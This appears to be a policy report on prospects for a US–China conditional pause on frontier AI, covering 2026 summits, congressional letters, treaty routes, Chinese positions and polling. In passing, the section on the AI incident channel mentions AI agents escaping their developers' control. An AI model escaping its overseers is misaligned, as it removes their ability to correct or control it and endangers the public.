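President Trump and his cabinet have done more to discuss AI with China than to limit it at home. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026), but he did not specify which guardrails. Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two countries to work out best practices for keeping advanced models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. That would serve both governments without slowing AI development in either country. In September the two presidents agreed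 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety.

After Amodei's essay, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials would meet to discuss next steps. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Vance presented them as proof that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vance and Bessent as members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

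The names are misleading because the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A force with that name need not be concerned with AI that far exceeds human ability. It does put some of the most senior people in the government in charge of the subject. They would be ready to advise Trump if he ever wanted to negotiate limits, but creating the group is not a step towards a pause.

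### Congress and a mutual pause

In Congress, too, the first response to the idea of a pause was to cite competition from rivals. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said that the rest of the world would not pause and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. The AI moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 was a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, not a pause in AI development. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

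The clearest congressional support for a coordinated pause came on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi in Washington. Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, asked Trump in a letter to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier AI. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in the development of advanced systems. The other signatories included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth.

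Senator Maria Cantwell and other senators treated enforcement as central to an AI agreement with China. They asked the two governments to discuss "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The senators pointed to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to check each other's nuclear weapons despite their hostility. They also said that stronger American safeguards should not wait for the talks.

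In the letter, the senators wanted domestic safeguards whatever China did, but a pause only if the United States and China both took part. They left the president to work out what would stop, for how long and on what evidence. They asked him only to consider the idea, so a senator could sign without supporting any particular treaty.

Other Democrats wrote to Trump that month. Representative Yassamin Ansari circulated a letter urging him to lead an international effort on a global AI framework (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). On 18 September, House Democrats including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera called for sustained talks with China on AI risks. According to the Indian news site Jagran, Senator Bernie Sanders thought the company leaders' September offers did not go far enough and urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause.

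Republican leaders were more cautious. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders, but warned against losing America's edge over China. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for action to slow development. Superville and Tang note that neither offered concrete steps.

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, made the fullest case against a treaty in a letter to cabinet members in May, which his office published in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026). Banks wrote that companies might be unable to control superintelligence, and he asked whether they should have to report incidents and share their test results. But he rejected arms control with China, arguing that China has a record of breaking commitments and that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He also wrote that America must be first to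 build AI that outperforms humans at AI research.

### Bills that depend on other countries

No bill in Congress appears to make limits on American AI training conditional on China accepting the same limits. In September 2026, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bill the two introduced in 2025 would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, regardless of what other countries did.

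The bills that do depend on foreign behaviour aim to hold China back. One, led by Republican Pete Ricketts and co-sponsored by Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, would have the government ask allies to restrict sales of chip-making machines to adversaries. If an ally refused, American controls would apply to its companies. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML. Another bill, from Republican Tom Cotton, would require location tracking on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42 to 0, and Republicans agreed to add both bills to the annual defence bill.

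A bipartisan majority may support denying chips to China, but only Democrats signed the letter about pausing AI jointly with China. Warren backed both on the same day, signing Van Hollen's letter and joining Schumer's news conference on chip controls. The two positions are compatible if the controls can be used in bargaining, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, but a control written into law is harder for a president to trade away. Cotton's chip tracking could be useful to a treaty, because inspectors would also need to know where chips are.

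In December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also wants a bipartisan joint congressional committee, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Cutting off chips would hold China back without its consent, so her plan relies less on a Chinese promise than the senators' letter does.

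### How the United States could join

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. With all 100 present, that means 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, and the 17 senators who asked Trump to consider a mutual pause would need 50 more votes. Presidents can avoid this vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law but is not a treaty under the Constitution.

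| Route | Who must approve | Example | Difficulty for an AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | New START, approved 71 to 26 in 2010 | A third of the Senate can block it |
| Executive agreement with Congress's approval | Majorities in both houses | 1972 freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers | Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | Nobody else | 1981 deal that freed American hostages in Iran | Gives the president little new power over companies |
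| Political commitment | Nobody else | 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | Not legally binding |

The 1972 agreement is the closest match to a short AI pause. It froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years while the two countries negotiated a more permanent agreement. Congress approved it by joint resolution and asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Congress could make a similar demand about chips.

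A president acting alone would face legal limits. Under a 1961 law, the government can accept militarily significant limits on American armed forces or armaments only through a treaty or new legislation. It is unclear whether a cap on AI training would count, but one that covered military AI probably would. The president would also need legal power over private companies. Export controls gave the administration a way to restrict Anthropic's models in June, but they govern who may receive a technology. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the government could stop a company from training a model in the United States.

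The Senate can also set its own participation condition. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement limiting rich countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted limits over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol did not meet that condition, and President Clinton never submitted it for approval. Also in 1997, senators considered conditions that would have kept the United States out of the Chemical Weapons Convention until Russia, China, Iran and others had ratified it. They voted to remove those conditions before approving the convention, 74 to 26. If an AI treaty already required China to join before it took effect, senators would have less reason to add a condition that China might read as a new demand.

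Approval by two-thirds of the Senate doesn't make a commitment permanent. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate, and Trump ended American participation in the Iran deal in 2018. A large Senate majority can still give China evidence that both parties support a pause, which makes the next president more likely to keep it.

### Which objections a Chinese commitment would answer

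American officials have given many reasons for not slowing down, and only some of them are about China.

| Objection | Who has made it | Would a commitment from China answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| China would overtake the United States | Trump, Vance, Johnson, Sacks | Yes, if the United States could verify it |
| China would cheat | Banks | Not without reliable inspection |
| America must be first to build AI that improves AI | Banks | No |
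| International bodies should not control AI | Kratsios | No, though a two-country deal might be more acceptable |
| A slowdown would hurt the economy | Trump | No |
| New rules would serve the leading companies | Sacks | No |
| The danger is exaggerated | Trump, Sacks | No |

The most common objection to a pause is that the United States could lose the AI race to China. In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Estimates by Finke and by Scher and colleagues are similar, and a lead of that length leaves time for a short pause without China.

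If China also paused, the United States would keep its relative position but still lose investment in data centres, whose construction has accounted for much of the American economy's growth in Trump's second term. Shares fell on the Monday after the September call for a slowdown. Objections based on sovereignty could grow stronger, because the inspections needed to make China's commitment credible would also have to take place in the United States.

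The last objection in the table may matter most. In the two-state game, suppose the United States has a 70% chance of finishing first. With no risk of catastrophe, racing would be worth +4 to it, and it would reject even a perfectly verified joint pause. It would prefer the pause only if it believed the chance of catastrophe was above about 4%. A president who thinks the danger is imaginary would therefore keep racing even if China offered to pause too.

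Banks takes the danger seriously, but the test he proposes would rule out most conditional agreements. He would discuss reciprocal action with China only on policies that America should adopt alone, even knowing that China might cheat. A safeguard that burdens America little passes this test, as does most of what Sheehan recommends. A long pause fails because pausing while China builds is America's worst outcome in the game. The test therefore excludes the measures that need a treaty, which are those worth taking only if both countries take them.

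## China's position and the US–China talks of 2026

The Chinese government does not appear to have offered to limit frontier AI if the United States does the same, but it has not ruled that out. Chinese officials regularly call for people to keep control of AI and for countries to manage its risks together. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and none of the agreements they announced limits AI development.

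### What Chinese officials have said

In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to halt AI at critical moments. That October, China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which declared that AI should stay under human control and that all countries have an equal right to develop and use it. The initiative also opposed using technological monopolies or unilateral restrictions to hold other countries back. A joint pause would fit China's call for human control, but it would conflict with the call for equal rights if it preserved an American lead.

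Xi repeated the point about human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The head of China's Ministry of State Security, its main intelligence agency, has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage such risks.

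Chinese promises to guard against AI's *anquan* risks are hard to interpret because the word means both safety and security. Such a promise could refer to a model escaping its developers' control, to foreign hackers or to writing that the Communist Party wants to suppress.

The closest thing to an official Chinese reply on a slowdown came on 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). China's commerce ministry also criticised the essay, according to Stan.

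Amodei had asked for two things at once, a slower pace for everyone and continued restrictions on selling chips to China. Guo objected to the confrontation and did not address the pace, so his answer doesn't show whether Beijing would accept a slowdown that came without the restrictions. (The editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" appeared in a state-run newspaper, which makes it weaker evidence of policy than a ministry's statement.)

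### Chinese scientists and companies

Some Chinese scientists go further than their government. Researchers at Tsinghua University signed the paper by Bengio and colleagues that asked governments to be ready to halt development. In March 2024 the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Hinton, Bengio and others in Beijing to propose "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

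Chinese companies have said less. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, voluntarily committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it had set. This commitment applies regardless of what rivals do. Alibaba, by contrast, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. Amodei has offered to slow down if Chinese companies do, but no head of a leading Chinese developer appears to have made a similar offer to American companies.

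None of these people can commit China to a treaty, but their support would help negotiators because a treaty requires Chinese experts who understand the tests and take the danger seriously. China clearly has some experts who do.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judges that the summit produced few major new deals. Sheehan reports that the two governments agreed afterwards to establish an official dialogue on AI. They had held one round of AI talks under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, but none since Trump returned to office.

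Some Americans hoped the new dialogue would discuss a slowdown directly. On 10 September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the two governments to use a September AI dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

Accounts differ on whether Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's meeting with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September was an AI dialogue. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, describes the meeting as economic and trade consultations and adds in its last line that the teams also discussed AI. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents. Both governments later announced when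 the "next exchange" would take place, so they probably counted the New York meeting as an earlier one.

The choice of negotiators matters for a conditional treaty because Bessent and He are responsible for tariffs and chip sales as well as AI, so they could trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Sheehan warns against such trades.

### Xi's visit to Washington

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

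Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the results of the talks. The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

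The American version is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese version uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both). The difference would matter in a treaty, though not in a dialogue, because negotiators could hardly ban superintelligence in a text that uses the word to mean AI in general.

Berkowitz notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. If the channel covers AI agents that escape their developers, as in the Hugging Face incident in July, the United States would have to tell China about failures at its own companies. Such reports could supply evidence for a risk condition. If the channel covers only attacks that one government might blame on the other, it could prevent a war started by mistake but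 would reveal little about how safely either country develops AI.

CBS News reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that both countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development.

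Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". But he also opposed global AI regulation at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

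Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on one substantive rule, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military operations. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the rule will work. Because it applies only to "major" operations, it might not cover a single drone that chooses its own target.

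| Meeting | Result on AI | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | Agreement to open a dialogue | Its subjects and dates |
| New York, 20 September | Discussion alongside trade talks | Whether this counted as the dialogue |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue and an incident channel | Which incidents each side must report |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in major military action, according to Bessent | What counts as major, and how to check |

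BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent described one. No official account of these meetings mentions discussion of a pause, a compute threshold or a slower pace. Seventeen American senators had asked Trump to raise the subject, and the presidents may have discussed it privately.

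By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the November exchange had taken place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These results cover only part of the early stages of MIRI's May 2026 sequence, which also include chip tracking and warnings of major training runs. An incident channel is for reporting trouble that has already happened, but a government that had agreed to pause would need to know about a training run before it finished.

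### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Meanwhile, China has been building an institution without the United States. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Besides China, the founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and others in Asia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

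China says WAICO is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance. Analysts describe it as a body for developing countries outside the EU's and G7's rules, and an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as speaking for those "being left behind in the AI race". Published accounts of the signing mention no training caps, inspections or other restrictions on AI. WAICO has little reason to start with restrictions if it wants to spread AI to poorer countries.

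Those accounts also give no rule for when the agreement takes effect. If the text has no such rule, every negotiating state would have to consent, as with MIRI's drafts. Founding agreements normally avoid this by setting a threshold. The agreement for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another institution that China proposed, needed at least ten ratifications from countries that together held half of the bank's initial capital. It met the capital condition in December 2015, six months after signing. China held about 30% of the capital, so it could not have met that condition alone.

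WAICO could adopt limits later, but China is the only leading AI developer among its members, so a WAICO limit on frontier training would in practice be a unilateral Chinese pause. After a US–China deal, WAICO might still help bring in countries that distrust an American-led agreement. The United States has shown no interest in using it that way, and the State Department's draft letter in August would have made governments choose between WAICO and the American supply-chain initiative.

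### Why Beijing might refuse a pause in second place

A pause would halt China's AI development while China was behind. Its disadvantage might last well beyond the pause, because the leading country could use its better models to earn money, design chips and strengthen its armed forces. For a government that insists on an equal right to develop AI, that is a serious drawback even if the pause is safe and everyone keeps to it.

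American policy makes China's cooperation harder to secure. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. If Washington asks for help with safety while restricting the chips China needs, she asks, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The Commerce Department's new restrictions, which came three days before the Shenzhen summit, are unlikely to have helped.

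Beijing may also expect its position to improve. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders agree, they have reason to want a pause soon, but if they expect their chipmakers to catch up in three years, they would do better to wait and negotiate from a stronger position.

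Verification is a further difficulty because the chip register in MIRI's draft could amount to a list of every chip that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of American export controls. China would probably want an amnesty for those chips before signing, and Congress would find that hard to accept.

### Why it might accept one

In the two-state game, China's best choice depends on how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is. As before, winning is worth +10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90. Suppose permanent second place under a pause is worth −6 to China, or −3 if the deal also eases chip controls. The table gives the chance of catastrophe above which China does better by accepting the pause than by racing.

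| China's chance of winning a race | Accepts second place at −6 if risk is above | Accepts second place at −3 if risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3% | Accepts at any risk |
| 50% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 10.6% | 7.4% |

If China expects to lose the race, it should therefore accept a pause even if it thinks the danger is small. If it thinks its chances are even, it should accept only if it is somewhat worried or gets something in return. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to threaten China with tighter restrictions would move it up the table's rows, while easing chip controls would move it to the right-hand column. A government cannot tighten and ease the same controls at once, but it could threaten to tighten them and offer to ease them.

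The terms of the pause could also make China's second place less permanent. If members stopped large training runs but kept building chip factories, China could use the time to close the gap in hardware, which would appeal to Beijing and worry Washington. China would also find a fixed-term pause with a review easier to accept than an open-ended freeze.

A pause would benefit China in ways other than helping it catch up. China would no longer have to fear that an American company might reach superintelligence first. It would also hold the same veto as the United States in MIRI's two-member council, a status that no existing AI body gives it. The Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a technology that nobody controls. It already requires developers to register and test their models, and Sheehan calls China's AI regulations the most extensive in the world. They began as controls on information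 and now extend to companion chatbots, the labelling of AI-generated content and, increasingly, AI agents. He thinks regulators managed this without dramatically slowing innovation. This suggests that Chinese leaders will accept controls on AI when they see a threat to order, though they have not yet accepted any that would greatly slow China's progress.

### Whether China could enforce a treaty at home

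Even if Beijing signed in good faith, China's political system might weaken the treaty. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. Chinese regulators are powerful but lack that independence. In 2020 they halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group days before trading was due to start, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. They can stop a powerful company when they have political backing, but presumably not against the leadership's wishes.

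Local governments may enforce a pause less reliably than the regulators. Provincial officials gain from the growth, investment and prestige that a successful AI laboratory brings. During the campaign against smog that began in 2013, some officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Officials could similarly protect a local AI company by delaying an inspection or overlooking a shipment of unregistered chips. The company might also split a large training run into parts, each below the compute threshold, and merge the results afterwards.

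Outside inspectors alone could not easily make up for this. MIRI's draft sets a quota of 20 challenge inspections a year. If one of 200 plausible hiding places were in use and inspectors had no tip, they would have a 10% chance of finding it in a year.

The smog campaign also points to an answer, since compliance improved once the central government bypassed local authorities and sent its own inspection teams. Civil nuclear power is another example. China's nuclear regulators answer to the Party, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency works with them and inspects some Chinese plants. A treaty could therefore require competence, open records and direct access instead of independence. It could also offer equipment and training to every member's inspectors, which would let outsiders see more of what happens locally without singling out Chinese officials. The Party committees inside Chinese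 technology companies might also help enforce a limit that the leadership supported.

This reply works only while the leadership supports the limit. Tighter control over officials and companies makes them less likely to break the treaty against Beijing's wishes, but it would also make it easier for Beijing to run a secret programme. A secret American project would face more risk from journalists, courts and Congress than a Chinese one, but without a new law the United States would struggle to prove to China that its signature bound American companies.

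## Public opinion on pausing alone and pausing together

Polls consistently find that most Americans want AI to slow down. They reveal less about a conditional treaty, because pollsters can ask three different questions:

- Is AI developing too fast?
- Should the United States slow down even if China doesn't?
- Should the United States slow down if China does too?

A person can support slowing AI development jointly with China but oppose slowing it alone, as Amodei did in December. Most published polls cover only the pace of AI, so campaigners who quote them have to guess what respondents assumed about China. For example, PauseAI cites 64% to 69% support for a pause when it calls on the United States to stop immediately, but does not say whether respondents expected China to stop too.

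### Whether AI is moving too fast

The best recent evidence comes from a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. The poll ran on 24–28 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei and other company leaders called for a slower pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. NORC chose its panel by random sampling, which usually represents the public better than a panel of volunteers.

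The September warnings seem to have changed the share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly very little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a July poll by YouGov (2026) both put it at 63%.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
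| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Results differ more between polls than between months. YouGov (2026) also reports 71% from a similar question in early May. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports only half in a September survey of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new group led by Alex Bores, a New York politician known for AI safety legislation.

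More adults want AI companies in the United States to slow down than to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered four options for what these companies should do. Forty-seven percent of adults chose to slow down, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated".

A pause gets more support when people can only accept or reject it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. Verasight told respondents that some experts wanted developers to temporarily stop work on AI that "can outperform humans at most tasks" and wait for stronger regulations. Sixty-seven percent favoured the idea and 16% opposed it. Some of the 67% would probably have preferred a slowdown if the survey had offered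 that option. Opinion may also have changed in the year between the two polls.

Quinnipiac's question is about American companies, so taken literally, it is about slowing down alone. But neither Quinnipiac's question nor Verasight's mentions what other countries would do, so a respondent who chose "stop" may have pictured the whole world stopping.

### Slowing down while China continues

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between safety and speed or competition. The polling company Change Research came closest to asking about acting alone, in a poll described in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar choice in a Fox News poll. Gallup asked about safety rules and speed without naming China.

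| Survey | Date and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
| Fox News (Balara) | December 2025, registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 for care |
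| Change Research (Swartz) | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules even if China may take the lead, or fewer rules | A majority for stricter rules |

These results count against the claim by some politicians that voters put beating China first. Even among Republicans, more respondents to the Change Research survey chose regulation than opposed it.

None of the three surveys asked about a pause. "Stricter rules" could mean a test that delays a product by a month, and almost anyone can favour being careful. A possible loss of the lead is also much less serious than the outcome state A fears in the two-state game, where its rival builds superintelligence and wins. The surveys therefore show majority support for safety rules that carry some competitive risk, but they don't establish that most Americans would support a halt to training large models while China continued.

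Many people also want the United States to stay ahead in AI. In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, a majority wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports similar support for U.S. leadership among 2,000 Americans.

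Support for competing with China looks weaker in a later poll. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the September AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of respondents said competing with China should be a high priority, while about 8 in 10 said this about keeping AI under human control. But respondents could rate both as important, so they didn't have to choose between them.

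### Slowing down if China does too

There is less evidence about a coordinated pause, and most of it concerns related subjects such as trust in China.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. Fifty-five percent supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Mandatory safety testing before release had more support, with 71% in favor and 13% opposed. Adding other countries to a proposal may therefore put some voters off, although the two questions differed in other ways. The coordination question was also about allies rather than rivals, and about standards, which are much easier to agree on than a pause.

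Distrust of China could reduce support for a joint pause. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI development. Naming the party instead of the country may have raised the figure, but the result matches Senator Banks' objection that China would cheat.

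Americans are more open to closer ties with China in general than to sharing AI research with it. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens in which 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and 15% a more distant one. Thirty-nine percent thought American companies should share medical research with Chinese companies, but only 10% thought they should share AI research, while 53% were opposed and 36% were not sure. This opposition may make it hard to defend even Sheehan's modest plan for the two countries to exchange methods of testing models.

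Academic surveys have come close to the right comparison without making it:

- *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, a 2025 paper, used one statement supporting a ban on AI smarter than humans and another supporting a *global* ban on data centres able to train it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) then averaged the answers with a third, about sentient machines, so the combined score cannot show whether the word "global" made a difference.
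- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured whether people in several countries wanted their government to help solve global problems even at some cost to national sovereignty. A treaty with foreign inspectors would have that cost, but the question was not about AI.
- GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 study, gave randomly chosen groups different arguments about an AI arms race with China. It concluded that warning people about the race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. The random assignment is what a pause survey needs, but the subject was an arms race.

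None of these surveys tested both versions of the pause on comparable groups, so they don't measure how much support differs between pausing alone and pausing together.

The missing experiment would be simple. A pollster could randomly assign each respondent one of three questions, asking whether the United States should pause its most advanced AI development:

1. even if China continues
2. if China agrees to pause too
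3. if China agrees to pause too and inspectors can confirm it.

With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about 4.4 points between two groups would probably not be due to chance. The whole survey would need only slightly more people than Change Research questioned in April.

If voters reason like state A, support should rise from the first version to the second. But someone who expects China to cheat would see little difference between them, because the other side would end up pausing alone in both. If voters think this way, most of the increase would come with the third version, and negotiators would learn how much verification matters to voters as well as to governments.

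### One ban, with 63% support or 21%

In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute, which presses for AI regulation, asked likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. The results show how much support for a policy depends on the alternative. One of the policies was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Choice | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
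|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Either 63% or 21% of voters prefer a ban, depending on the alternatives offered, so campaigners and opponents could each cite an accurate figure that supports their side. The two figures are consistent because many voters probably like standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was data centres with AI rules rather than without them.

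This matters for a conditional treaty because voters in a real campaign would also hear about the alternatives. They might like a pause with China until an opponent offers mandatory testing instead. As early as 2024, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME that people wanted AI development with guardrails and that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option".

Smaller changes in wording can have little effect. In April 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's letter, YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause on random groups of Americans. Support was 58% with no background information, 61% when the question mentioned the pause's supporters, and 60% when it gave both sides. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) used more neutral wording and estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, and 20% were neutral. These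 polls are now out of date, since they came before most people had used an AI agent or heard of one escaping its developers.

Sponsors can influence results by choosing the questions and their order. In October 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, giving weapons and blackmail as examples. The group's *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63% said yes. The next question in the published results was whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 76% said yes. People who have just thought about chemical weapons are probably more likely to demand proof of safety.

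Still, sponsorship doesn't explain the general pattern. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate one until developers prove AI safe, slightly less than the 67% in Verasight's survey. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American competitiveness with China, yet its survey found 80% support for keeping safety rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference in a poll for a coalition of artists and musicians, whose main interest is copyright.

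Many respondents also know little about the subject. In YouGov's May survey, 30% could not say how China's AI research compared with the average country's, and 25% could not say how America's did. Polls that leave out a "not sure" option record some of that uncertainty as opinion. Pew's February question about the pace of AI included the option, and 16% chose it. People without a firm view may also change their minds once they hear a serious argument about China, so support for a pause when the issue is getting little attention poorly predicts support during a treaty debate.

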